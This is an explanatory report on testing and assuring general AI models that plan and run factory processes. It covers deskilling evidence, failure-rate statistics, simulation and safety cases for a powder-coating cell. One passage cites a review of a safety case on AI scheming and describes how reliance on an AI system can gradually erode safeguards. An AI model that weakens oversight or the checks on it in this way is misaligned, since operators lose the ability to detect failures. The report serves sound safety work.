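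*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hörmann, 2016) gives more reason to worry about manual skills. In the study, 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a landing approach by hand. The study compared short-haul crews with long-haul crews, who get less practice, and found that practice predicted precision better than total flying experience did. But it did not randomly assign pilots to short or long routes, so other differences between the crews could have contributed.

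Pilots may not notice their skills declining. In another study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres without automation. They believed they were still highly skilled, but their flying on all five was below the standard for a US airline transport pilot certificate. A plant therefore shouldn't rely on asking its engineers whether they could manage without the model.

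The studies of pilots apply best to control-room operators, who also supervise an automated system and may have to take over quickly. For engineers who plan production, losing cognitive skills matters more than losing manual ones. These engineers might also lose more skill than pilots do, because airlines regularly test pilots in simulators and few factories do anything similar for their planners.

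### Evidence on novices

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) report a randomised trial by Anthropic on learning at work. They gave 52 mostly junior programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks using an unfamiliar library of ready-made code. Half had an AI assistant that could write the whole program on request. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

The assisted group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, a gap of 0.738 standard deviations, which is large for such a short session. The assisted group finished about two minutes sooner, but this could be due to chance. Anthropic says the gap in scores was widest on debugging questions, which test whether someone can find out why code is wrong. An engineer checking a model's plan needs a similar skill. Anthropic hypothesizes that the unassisted programmers learned more because they ran into more errors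 and had to fix them.

The researchers also watched screen recordings and sorted the assisted programmers by how they used the AI.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it fix or check their code repeatedly | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| Asked a few questions, then handed over the work | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Handed over everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
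| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| Asked for code with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions about the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

The 12 people who asked for explanations or about concepts averaged about 69%, roughly the same as those who worked without AI. This suggests a plant could use a model without stopping its engineers from learning. But the groups were tiny, and because people chose how to use the assistant, the better learners may have been more curious to begin with.

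Other trials have had mixed results. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), 41% of students who had used AI couldn't recall any line of their own program 48 hours later, compared with 4% of those who had worked without it. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) reports that students who studied with AI scored 0.15 to 0.27 standard deviations higher on a later test without it, depending on which suspected rule-breakers the researchers excluded. A smaller gain remained after a week. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) adds that the gains were concentrated among students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Students who used it to write text lost their gains once they no longer had access to it.

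These figures don't apply directly to a factory, because engineers there learn of their mistakes more slowly. A programmer can run a program and see an error within seconds, whereas an engineer may wait hours for a batch to cool or months for a customer to return a part. Engineers therefore have fewer chances to learn from mistakes, which could make each chance more valuable. A model that explained each recipe might also help engineers more than programmers, because engineers would otherwise learn so slowly. Trials that last an hour or a week cannot show which effect is larger over a career.

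### Shop-floor knowledge and hasty reviews

A technician may know from the sound of the exhaust fan that its bearing is wearing out. If that knowledge isn't in any manual or sensor record, a model cannot learn it from the plant's data. How quickly the plant loses such knowledge depends on which tasks the model takes over. A model that only writes recipes leaves technicians beside the oven, where they can still teach each other. If the model also runs the oven and schedules its maintenance, technicians have fewer reasons to be there and so fewer chances to pass on what they know.

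Interviewing technicians before they leave would save part of what they know. But Bainbridge argues that people develop knowledge of a process by using it and seeing the results, and understand little of it from classroom teaching alone. A written note about the fan's sound may mean nothing to someone who has never heard it. Zhang deliberately leaves tacit craft knowledge out of an account of which kinds of thinking that agents could take over, so the account doesn't show how much of this knowledge a model could replace.

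Hasty approval is a different problem, because it can get worse as the model improves. Suppose an engineer reviews 40 plans a day. If 2% are wrong, the engineer will see a wrong one on most days, but if only 0.1% are wrong, one will appear about every five working weeks. The better model produces far fewer bad parts, but it also gives the engineer much less reason to check each plan carefully. If the engineer then corrects fewer plans because of less careful checking, the human intervention ratio falls, which is treated as a success.

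Budzyń and colleagues cite two experiments that fit this pattern. In one, doctors moved their eyes less during colonoscopies when software was looking for polyps. In the other, doctors reading breast scans detected less when they expected AI support. Inspectors who expect a machine to find defects may behave similarly, though they would probably see defects more often than these doctors see tumours.

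Bainbridge also questioned whether a reviewer can do the job. If a plant uses a computer to make a decision because human judgement isn't good enough, the reviewer has no sound basis for rejecting the computer's choice. This would apply to a schedule that balances hundreds of orders, but less to the recipe for one part, which an engineer can check against the powder supplier's instructions.

### Reasons to worry less

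Factories are losing experts as the workforce ages, whether or not they use AI. If a plant's last process planner retires next year, then without a model the plant may have nobody who can plan a new part. A model that preserved even half of the planner's knowledge would be an improvement.

Models can also teach people. Fan describes a trial by Kumar and colleagues in which 968 people practised empathic communication while an AI assessed and guided them. They improved by 0.98 standard deviations on most of the measures. The method could suit a plant because the learner does the work and the AI comments on it, although baking powder coatings is a very different skill from talking to people.

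Some skills aren't worth keeping. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, so nobody needs to know how to control an oven by hand if it can safely turn itself off. Manual skill also doesn't help with failures that develop in seconds. Similarly, Anthropic expects programmers will have less need to remember exact code syntax as AI tools spread.

It is harder to say whether people can stay able to judge plans without regularly making them. If they can, a plant could let most planning skills lapse and train its engineers only as reviewers. The debugging results suggest that beginners can't, but an engineer who has already planned thousands of parts may be able to. How much planning skill a plant needs in reserve also depends on how long its customers will wait. A plant whose orders can wait three weeks could have got through the suspension of Fable 5 without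 planning anything by hand.

### Manual runs, drills and apprenticeships

The simplest remedy is regular practice. Bainbridge suggested giving operators control of the process for a short period in each shift. Engineers could similarly plan one order in 20 without the model. With 40 orders a day and an extra hour for each manual plan, this would take two extra hours of an engineer's time a day. Haslbeck and Hörmann, whose results support this kind of practice, suggest that pilots alternate more often between long and short routes. Organisations may still discourage manual practice. AirlineRatings' *Cockpit automation leading to airline industry complacency* cites a 2019 survey in which only 36% of pilots said their airline's policy supported manual flying without restrictions.

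The colonoscopy study is a reason not to expect too much from manual runs. Those doctors worked without AI about half the time, far more than one case in 20, and their detection rate still fell. If the AI caused the decline, that much practice without it did not maintain their attention or their results.

Fault drills can prepare people for situations too rare to meet in normal work. According to Bainbridge, a very simple simulator can teach people how a process behaves, but they need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so she recommends teaching general strategies. For the oven, that might mean teaching people to compare several sensors before trusting any of them.

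A plant could also drill its reviewers by adding known bad plans to their queue, while software keeps those plans from reaching the machines. This would give reviewers more errors to find and show how often they miss one. But Bainbridge warns against making a computer appear to fail more often than it does, because operators will stop trusting it. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted, and revealing each one afterwards, would help.

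Engineers could also write down their own answer before they see the model's. An engineer who predicted 20 minutes at 180°C for a steel bracket would probably notice a plan for 12 minutes. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that future studies examine "cognitive forcing techniques", which make people think before they accept advice. However, writing predictions adds work. Bainbridge describes a study in which computer assistance made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer as well. A plant might therefore ask for predictions only on unfamiliar or expensive orders.

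The strongest evidence for a remedy comes from novices. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school mathematics students. Those who practised with an ordinary AI tutor later scored 17% lower on an exam without it than students who had never used AI. A second group used the same model with instructions to give hints instead of solutions, and showed no statistically detectable deficit. An apprentice could plan an order first and get hints from the model, while an experienced engineer decides what goes to the oven. Too little help can also fail, as in a semester-long trial by Alsaiari and colleagues, where students who received only prompts to reflect on their work revised it less often than those who received direct feedback.

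Apprenticeships are expensive, and part of the benefit goes to competitors when trained engineers change jobs. A company that can get good plans from a model today has little financial reason to train someone who will be useful in five years. This weak incentive may be a bigger obstacle to training engineers than the difficulty of finding a teaching method that works.

### A long-term test

Companies that use AI can easily measure the work their employees produce with it, but this doesn't show what the employees could do alone. In a logic-puzzle experiment, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people's scores with AI overstated how well they later did without it. Fan proposes measuring unassisted ability at the start (*K*₀) and again after a period of use (*K*₁), including on new problems. The quantity of interest is the change:

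Δ*K* = *K*₁ − *K*₀

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) shows how researchers could connect everyday practice with independent tests. Yao followed 10,419 users of a programming website from 2018 to 2025 and linked them to entrants in supervised, in-person contests that prohibit AI. But people have to qualify for those contests, so the entrants aren't typical. A factory study would have to test everyone, including engineers who had moved to other jobs.

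Such a study could randomly assign production lines at many plants to one of three arrangements and follow their engineers for five years. The model would provide finished plans on some lines and comment on plans the engineers had already made on others, while the remaining lines would keep their present method. Every year, without the model, the engineers would plan an unfamiliar order, diagnose a fault on a simulator and review plans that contained some errors. Assessors would not know which arrangement each engineer had used.

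Comparing experts with their earlier results would show whether they had lost skill, and comparing new engineers across the groups would show whether they were learning. The researchers could also plant errors in the engineers' routine reviews to distinguish lost skill from hasty approval. An engineer who finds an error in the annual test but misses a similar one at work probably still has the skill but is reviewing too hastily. To track shop-floor knowledge, the researchers could ask technicians to list each machine's quirks at the start and check later how many of them anyone still knew.

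The study would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *d* standard deviations between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

*n* ≈ 16 ÷ *d*²

That is about 30 people for a difference as large as the one in Anthropic's trial, but about 220 for a difference of 0.27. Both numbers would be higher because engineers at the same plant learn from one another. Few manufacturers have that many process engineers, so several companies would have to take part.

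If engineers who received finished plans did as well after five years as those who planned by hand, plants could safely drop much of the practice. If they did worse but the engineers who planned first kept up, the problem would be how plants use the model. If all three groups got worse as experienced colleagues retired, the model would not be the main cause. A plant that wants to take part has to test its engineers before the model takes over their planning, because it can't measure their starting ability afterwards.

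## How much testing would be enough

A yearly test can show whether engineers still know how to plan a part. Testing the model is harder because the plant's operators want to know about failures that may happen only once in thousands of orders. Whether general tests of the model can replace tests of each task depends on how many trials a convincing test needs and which trials count towards it.

### The 3/n rule

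Suppose a model fails on a share *p* of the orders for some task. The chance that it completes *n* independent orders without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If that chance is below 5%, a model with this failure rate would very probably have failed at least once, so a clean record is good evidence that the true rate is lower. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

For small *p*, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, which gives:

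*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

| Failure rate to show | Clean trials | Working days at 40 orders a day |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10 | 29 | Less than 1 |
| Below 1 in 100 | 299 | About 7 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | About 75 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | About 750 |

A single failure raises the number of trials needed to show a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 from about 3,000 to about 4,700. The plant needs a separate set of trials for each kind of task whose results it can't pool with others. If its 40 daily orders are split equally among 20 kinds of task, each kind gets two orders a day, and 3,000 trials of each would take six years.

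Engineers usually measure dangerous failures per hour of operation. If failures happen at a constant rate λ, the chance of none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), so the same reasoning gives *t* ≈ 3 ÷ λ. Showing fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours, the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2, therefore takes about 3 million hours without one. That is 342 years on one production line, or 3.4 years on 100 comparable lines. Even 3.4 years is far longer than the six months that GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT.

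Recent robot tests are much smaller. *ScaleVLA* (2026) describes a robot model with 552 billion parameters. In its real-robot evaluation, each model had ten trials under familiar conditions and 15 under unfamiliar ones, and an operator judged success. Ten trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate is below 26%. *HAF-VLA* (2026) also uses ten runs per task, on humanoid robots, but reports the uncertainty. For a method that succeeded once in ten runs, the 95% interval for the success rate was 2% to 40%.

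These papers mainly compare methods, which takes fewer trials when the difference is large. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, calculates that detecting a difference as small as 60% versus 70% success takes about 356 trials per model. It also describes a method that checks results as they arrive and can stop early, which saves up to 32% of the trials. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) evaluated seven models in more than 800 robot trials of 90 seconds each, but could try each variant of a task only once per model. At that length, 3,000 trials of one task would take 75 hours per model, plus the time to reset the scene. A company could do that for one task, but probably not for hundreds.

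### What the rule assumes

The rule assumes that the trials are independent and resemble real use, that the system doesn't change, and that someone notices every failure. Each of these assumptions is harder to meet with a general-purpose model.

A general model's past orders may be a poor guide to its future ones because it receives new kinds of order, whereas a crack detector inspects much the same castings every day, so last month's are a fair sample of next month's. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a program's reliability depends on the environment it is used in, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another.

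Repeated trials may add little information. If a plant runs each of 30 orders 100 times and the model handles a given order the same way every time, the 3,000 trials count as only 30 independent ones, and the upper bound on the failure rate is 10% instead of 0.1%. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials can also be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) accounts for correlation with a statistical model in which a failure can change the probability that the next run fails.

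The system may change even if the supplier leaves the model alone. The agents that Zhang describes remember earlier jobs and adapt, so the agent that plans order 3,000 differs slightly from the one that planned order 1. Engineers may also correct a mistake during the test. Littlewood and Strigini argue that a correction can introduce a new fault, and that the only apparent way to rule this out is another long run without failure. Strictly, the count of failure-free trials therefore restarts from zero after each correction.

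If inspection catches only half of the failures, the plant needs twice as many clean trials. Inspection may catch none of the failures if the coating takes a year to peel. A safety monitor can be even harder to judge. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain that if a monitor stops a car and nothing bad happens, this doesn't show that stopping was necessary. Similarly, when the powder-coating oven's checker rejects a plan, nobody sees whether the plan would have ruined the batch. Salako and Muhammad also show that records which don't separate false alarms from missed dangers can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously.

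### The 1993 arguments

Littlewood and Strigini were writing mainly about systems such as aircraft computers, which had to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion hours. They showed that an assessor with no prior knowledge who sees a program run for *t* hours without failing should give it only a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours. Any greater confidence has to come from something other than the test. In one of their examples, a program runs for 1,000 hours without failing. To conclude that it has an even chance of lasting a million hours, the assessor must, before the test began, have already given it a 46% chance of lasting that long.

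Finding and fixing faults gets slower too, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first. In a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini examined, total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA. For a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, they calculated that testers running 10,000 copies at once would wait 114 years on average for the first failure.

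Few factory tasks need reliability this high, so these papers don't show that testing an industrial model is pointless. Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini denied setting a single numerical limit for all software. The limit depends on the system, the available evidence and how much testing the owner can afford. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the IEC 61508 standard recommends statistical testing, with the caveat that it can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

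### Using evidence from before the test

Assessors often do know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian methods combine that knowledge with the test results, but normally require a probability for every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, ask for much less. The assessor states only a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than some target ε. The method, conservative Bayesian inference, then assumes the least favourable set of beliefs that fits this statement. After *n* clean trials, the odds that the failure rate is below *p* are at least:

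θ ÷ (1 − θ) × ((1 − ε) ÷ (1 − *p*))ⁿ

95% confidence means odds of 19 to 1. The table applies the formula to a claim of fewer than 1 failure in 1,000, with a target of 1 in 10,000.

| Confidence before the test that the target is met | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | About 5,700 |
| 50% | About 3,300 |
| 90% | About 830 |

The 3/n rule requires about 3,000 trials for the same claim, so prior evidence can greatly reduce the testing needed. A sceptic, however, needs more trials than the rule suggests. Trials without failures also can't support a claim stricter than the target.

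The crux is where a confidence of 90% would come from. Zhao and colleagues' example is a self-driving car with a simple safety subsystem that doesn't use machine learning, so engineers can verify it by conventional methods. A supporter of general models would prefer to rely on the model's record at other tasks. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of argument, which they applied to methods of developing software. If all *n* earlier cases met a requirement and the assessor began with no opinion, the chance that the next case meets it is:

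(*n* + 1) ÷ (*n* + 2)

If a model had met the 1-in-10,000 target on all eight earlier tasks, the plant could therefore be 90% confident that it would do so on the ninth, and testing that task would take only 830 trials. If the model had met the target on all 18 earlier tasks, confidence would reach 95% and the plant could skip the test. This is probably the best statistical case for letting general testing replace task-specific testing.

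It has two weaknesses. Showing that a model meets the target takes about 30,000 failure-free trials per task, or 240,000 for eight tasks, although some of these could come from ordinary production. The new task must also be similar to the old ones, but Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure this similarity for software. A model can design parts that fit together but don't work, so tasks that look alike to a customer may not be alike for the model.

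Bayesian methods can also carry evidence over to a new version or site. Zhao and colleagues give an example in which a self-driving car has completed 69 million miles without a fatality, enough to show that it is as safe as a human driver. A new version needs another 19 million miles if assessors are 99% confident that it is no worse, but 170 million if they are only 80% confident. The second figure is higher than the first version's 69 million partly because the assessors have no separate evidence that the new version meets the target.

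*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) studies a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In its numerical example, 1,000 clean scenarios in winter replace only about 120 in summer, even though the assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous. A plant that moved a model from steel to titanium would have less reason to be that confident.

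### Simulation

Simulation makes testing faster, especially for decisions that are rare in normal operation. Butler and Finelli calculated that if each test takes a tenth of a second, a system that receives ten inputs a second would need over a million years of testing to meet their aircraft requirement, but one that receives a single input a day would need only 1.32 years. They warned that systems that receive inputs less often usually take longer to process each one, and that someone has to decide whether each answer is right.

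Testing a production planner would be slow, mainly because its plans have to be checked. If a model needs a minute to plan an order, it could plan 3,000 in 50 hours. An engineer who spent five minutes checking each plan would need 250 hours, or more than six weeks of full-time work. Software could check the plans faster, but the test result would then depend on whether that software was correct. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini observed that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, which made doubts about the test equipment and the method of judging answers more important.

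The simulator also has to reproduce the failures that matter. Suppose one order in 500 fails because a worn door seal leaves a corner of the oven cold. If the simulator assumes a new seal, a million simulated orders will not reveal the problem. Engineers could run the same 300 orders in both the oven and the simulator. If the results never differed, they could conclude that the two disagree on fewer than 1% of orders, but that would be too weak to support a claimed failure rate of 1 in 1,000.

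Developers of self-driving cars already use simulation heavily. Zhao and colleagues report that by 2020 Waymo had driven more than 20 million miles on roads and more than 10 billion in simulation. Salako and Muhammad describe researchers who replay simulated drives with a safety monitor switched on, to see what its intervention changes. This helps them judge the monitor, but the result depends on the simulation.

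### Searching for rare failures

Testers can look for failures where they expect them instead of testing at random. Suppose that 1 order in 100 gives dimensions in inches, and that the model gets 1 in 20 of these wrong but never fails on other orders. Its overall failure rate is then 1 in 2,000, so random testing would need 2,000 orders on average to find a failure, while testing only orders in inches would need 20.

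To convert the result into an overall rate, testers need to know how common these orders are. If 3 orders in 100 used inches, the true rate would be three times as high. Importance sampling is a formal version of this method, and researchers have applied it to self-driving systems. Salako and Muhammad caution that such methods typically need detailed failure data, validated simulation models or a complete statement of prior beliefs.

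Searching for failures is much better at finding them than at showing that few exist. In the example, 60 clean trials on orders in inches would bound failures on those orders at 0.05% of all orders, half of a 0.1% allowance. Showing that failures on the other 99% of orders stay within the remaining half would take about 6,000 clean trials. The search reduces the total number of trials needed only if the plant has another reason to trust the model on ordinary orders.

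### Grouping similar tasks

If a plant tested 20 kinds of part 150 times each without a failure, the 3,000 pooled trials would show an average failure rate below 1 in 1,000. For any one part, the trials would show only a rate below 2%. A model that failed on 2% of orders for one part and never on the others would reach both limits, since its average across the 20 parts would be 1 failure in 1,000.

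Pooling therefore works if the failure rates are similar, or if the mix of orders stays the same and only the average matters. A robot experiment in *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) shows that success rates on similar tasks can diverge when conditions change. With familiar camera positions, one model succeeded in 80 of 90 attempts at three tasks, including 25 of 30 attempts to take headphones off a stand. With new camera positions, it succeeded in 48 of 90 attempts (53%). It still closed a laptop lid in 26 of 30 attempts (87%), but took the headphones off the stand in only 5 of 30 (17%). The 95% interval for the pooled rate, 43% to 63%, includes neither task's rate.

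*CUBICS* (2026) describes a more careful approach for automated driving, which is to estimate reliability separately for each kind of situation and update the estimates as evidence arrives. For the oven, engineers might make separate estimates for thin parts, thick parts and parts with deep recesses, but each group would need its own trials.

### A separate safety function

The plant can save the most testing by not relying on the model alone to meet the strictest requirement. It could show that the model overheats the oven less than once per 1,000 hours, and that the thermostat fails to cut the heat less than once in 1,000 such events. Multiplying the two rates gives less than one fire per million hours. Testing the model then takes 3,000 hours without overheating, or 125 days on one line, instead of the 342 years needed to show that the model alone meets the fire limit. Engineers can establish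 the thermostat's failure rate with ordinary calculations and tests.

Littlewood and Strigini recommended this kind of separation in 1993, because a small, simple subsystem is easier to evaluate. They cited guidance for the British nuclear industry that engineers should never assume safety-critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower overall risk had to add other protection.

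The multiplication is valid only if the thermostat still works in the situations that the model creates. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991) shows how much can depend on such an assumption. In its example, three versions of a program run once a second and vote on every answer, and each version fails once in a million runs. If the versions fail independently, the chance of a system failure within an hour is about 1 in 100 million. Without that assumption, it could be as high as 1 in 100, and proving that joint failures are rare enough would take as much testing as proving that a single program is reliable enough.

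Engineers have a physical reason to expect independent failures from a thermostat with its own sensor and switch, but not from three programs written from the same specification. However many overheating tests the thermostat passed, they would not reveal a hazard it can't sense, such as the solvent vapour. The plant still has to count orders completed without weak coatings, although it can probably accept peeling paint much more often than fires.

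## What an operator would need before letting the model act

Suppose the powder-coating plant has tested 3,000 orders without finding a weak coating. Its manager still can't tell from that number whether next year's orders will be similar, or who would notice if a sensor drifted. An assurance case addresses such questions in one structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting.

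### Claims, evidence and doubts

When the document is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), Britain formally introduced the method for its nuclear industry in 1965, and engineers are supposed to maintain the case from the start of development until the system is retired.

The writer of a safety case starts with a top claim about the system and splits it into sub-claims, each small enough to support with evidence such as a test result or a calculation. The writer also records "defeaters", specific reasons to doubt a claim. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think a claim is false, from undercutting ones, which only give a reason to doubt it. For example, a returned part with peeling paint rebuts the claim that the coatings hold. Discovering that the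 laboratory tested only flat panels, when half the parts have deep recesses, undercuts the claim, because the coatings may be fine but the test no longer shows it.

*Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems* (Adler and Klaes, 2022) proposes using assurance cases for machinery that relies on machine learning. The standards that prescribe measures for each safety integrity level were written without machine learning in mind, so engineers would instead choose their own measures and argue that these are sufficient. Someone would then have to judge whether the argument is sound, which is harder than checking a design against a table of prescribed measures.

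### A case for one powder-coating cell

In this invented example, a production cell consists of a spray booth, a powder-coating oven and a conveyor. The model chooses the order of the jobs and sets the baking temperature and time. People load the parts, choose the powder and restart the oven if the thermostat trips.

The top claim is that, for the listed parts and powders, the model can run the cell without making injuries more likely than they are now, and that fewer than 1 in 1,000 orders will leave the plant with a weak coating.

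| Sub-claim | Evidence | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| **Envelope:** the model acts only on orders inside the operating envelope | Trial orders from outside it | The order form may omit something important |
| **Hazards:** no permitted action can injure anyone while the safeguards work | Hazard analysis and thermostat tests | Engineers may have missed a hazard |
| **Quality:** the model's plans produce sound coatings | Offline tests, shadow mode and product measurements | Some coatings peel only after a year |
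| **Recovery:** staff notice failures and can return to conventional control | Drills with planted faults | Slow sensor drift sets off no alarm |
| **Change:** the evidence applies to the system now in use | Version records and regular test orders | The supplier may change its servers without notice |

The envelope claim is probably the weakest. The evidence for hazards and quality covers only orders inside the envelope, so it gives little assurance if other orders get through. Engineers can test the boundary only with the unusual orders they think of, so the order for solvent-washed parts could still get through.

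The plant could make the claim much stronger by accepting only 100 known part numbers and putting every part through the plant's own water-based wash, so that the part's earlier history matters less. But the model would then only be scheduling 100 familiar parts, not taking any request. How much of the model's generality a plant can use therefore depends largely on how well the plant can defend this claim.

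### Six steps towards independent action

Draft rules for medicine factories already contain much of the method for gathering this evidence. The draft *Annex 22* from PIC/S, an international association of medicines inspectorates, covers AI in good manufacturing practice, the quality rules for making drugs. It would bar language models from uses that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, but a plant in another industry could borrow its procedure for testing narrower models.

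The thresholds in this table are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence needed to advance | Event that forces a step back |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Define the operating envelope | Engineers and the checking software sort 100 sample orders the same way | The software accepts an order that the engineers would exclude |
| 2. Analyse hazards | Every listed hazard has a tested safeguard that works without the model | A near miss of a kind not on the list |
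| 3. Test offline | The model meets limits set beforehand for each kind of part | Staff have used the test orders to improve the model's instructions |
| 4. Run in shadow mode | The model meets the same limits on live orders | Late or missing data leads to bad plans |
| 5. Allow approved actions | Reviewers catch planted bad plans, and approved plans give sound coatings | Reviewers miss a planted plan, or an approved batch fails |
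| 6. Allow limited independent action | To widen the limits: a set number of orders without a serious failure | A safety function trips, or a product fails its measurement |

PIC/S would have an expert on the process describe the model's envelope, meaning the inputs it will receive, including rare variations, and approve the description before testing starts. Engineers can quickly check whether the description is clear by sorting sample orders into those inside the envelope and those outside it. If two engineers disagree about a 5 mm bracket with a 6 mm flange, the software can't be expected to sort it correctly.

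**Hazards.** *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) mentions research that combines two conventional methods in safety cases for networked factories. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), engineers take each setting and ask what would happen if it were higher, lower, later or missing. For example, a late instruction from the model could apply one batch's temperature to the next. A fault tree starts from an accident, such as a fire, and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. In both methods, engineers can assume that the model gives the worst instruction the software permits, so they don't need to predict what it will do.

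They should also look for ways the model could gradually weaken the safeguards. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes "precursor pathways", in which people's reliance on one AI system erodes defences they need when a later system fails. In the cell, technicians might stop testing the thermostat because the model has never let the oven get hot enough to trip it.

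**Offline tests.** The PIC/S draft says a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so the plant first has to know how often its engineers' recipes fail, and count the failures if nobody has. The draft also bars people who have seen the test data from training the model, unless they work alongside a colleague who hasn't. For a rented model, the equivalent is to keep the test orders from whoever writes its instructions. The plant can't inspect the developer's training data, but the plant's recent, unpublished orders are unlikely to be in it.

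In **shadow mode**, the model receives live data and the plant records its decisions without letting them take effect. This reveals practical problems such as slow answers and missing sensor readings, but it is less useful for checking whether the decisions were right. Suppose the model and the engineers choose the same recipe for 2,700 of 3,000 orders. Normal production tests the model's choices only for those 2,700. To test the other 300, the plant could coat a spare panel for each and bake it by the model's recipe. If it tried only 60 panels and all were sound, the model could still fail on about 5% of the disagreements, or 0.5% of all orders, which is five times the limit in the top claim.

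Shadow mode also doesn't test how the model handles the results of its own decisions. The model might schedule the hottest job first, which would leave the oven too warm for the next batch, but in shadow mode the oven follows the engineers' schedule.

**Approved actions.** At this stage, the model's plans take effect, but only after an engineer accepts them. Errors planted in the plans show whether the engineer is still reading them. If a plant tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the final decision, the draft annex requires the plant to monitor that person's performance, as it would for any manual process.

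The plant could begin with one kind of part, during staffed shifts, and let the model adjust an approved recipe on its own by at most 5°C in temperature and two minutes in time. Operators would then widen one limit at a time, so that they could tell which change had caused a problem.

Before it starts, the plant should write down which events force a step back, because a manager with a late order will easily find a reason to dismiss a failure. How far back to go depends on which sub-claim the event contradicts. A wrong baking time for a familiar part sends the model back to offline tests. If a solvent-washed part reaches the oven, the engineers have to redo the envelope, because they gathered all the later evidence assuming that no such part would get there.

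### What has to continue afterwards

Software can check each order against the envelope, but these checks don't detect changes in the overall mix of orders. If parts more than 4 mm thick rise from 5% of orders to 40%, every order may still be inside the envelope even though the measured failure rate no longer applies. PIC/S therefore asks for regular measurement of drift in the inputs. It also suggests that a model with very low confidence in an answer could mark the case "undecided". This suits a crack detector with a well-tested confidence score better than a language model, whose stated confidence may not reliably indicate whether it is right.

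A person or separate software should randomly choose which parts to measure and store the results where the model can't edit them. To catch coatings that peel months later, the plant could keep a coated panel from each week's production and retest it after six and twelve months. These tests would reveal a bad recipe too late to save the first batches, but the plant could then stop using it.

If a customer returns a part, staff need to be able to reconstruct how the model chose its recipe. Running the model again may give a different answer, so the log has to contain everything relevant at the time:

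- the order as it arrived, and the sensor readings the model received
- the model version, its instructions and the service that ran it
- each tool the model used and the reply it got
- the proposed plan, the checker's decision and the name of anyone who approved it
- what the PLC actually did, and the product measurements

Belliardi warns that auditing autonomous agents may not be possible and lists support for logs and audits among the standards industry still lacks. A plant can at least test its own logs by choosing a finished part at random every few months and asking someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct its recipe from them.

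Staff should report near misses as well as failures. When the thermostat stops an overheating oven, the safeguard has worked, but the event still helps show how often the model or the controls cause overheating. Operators are more likely to report such events if they don't expect to be blamed. The reports would also help the model's supplier and other plants that use the same model.

Finally, the plant needs a rule for which changes reopen the case. PIC/S would require it to assess any change to the model, the surrounding system, the process or the physical objects the model deals with, and to justify any decision not to retest. For the cell, the rule might look like this:

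| Change | What the plant repeats |
|---|---|
| A replacement temperature sensor of the same type | Calibration, and a comparison with a second sensor |
| New instructions for the model | Offline tests |
| A new safety filter at the supplier | A standard set of orders, then full offline tests if more of them fail |
| A new model version | Offline tests and shadow mode |
| A new powder or thicker parts | Every step, for the affected orders |

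An agent that remembers earlier jobs is a difficult case because the draft annex does not allow critical applications to use models that keep learning during use. A plant could freeze the agent's memory and update it only at scheduled reviews, but the plant would then lose some of the benefit of an agent that adapts.

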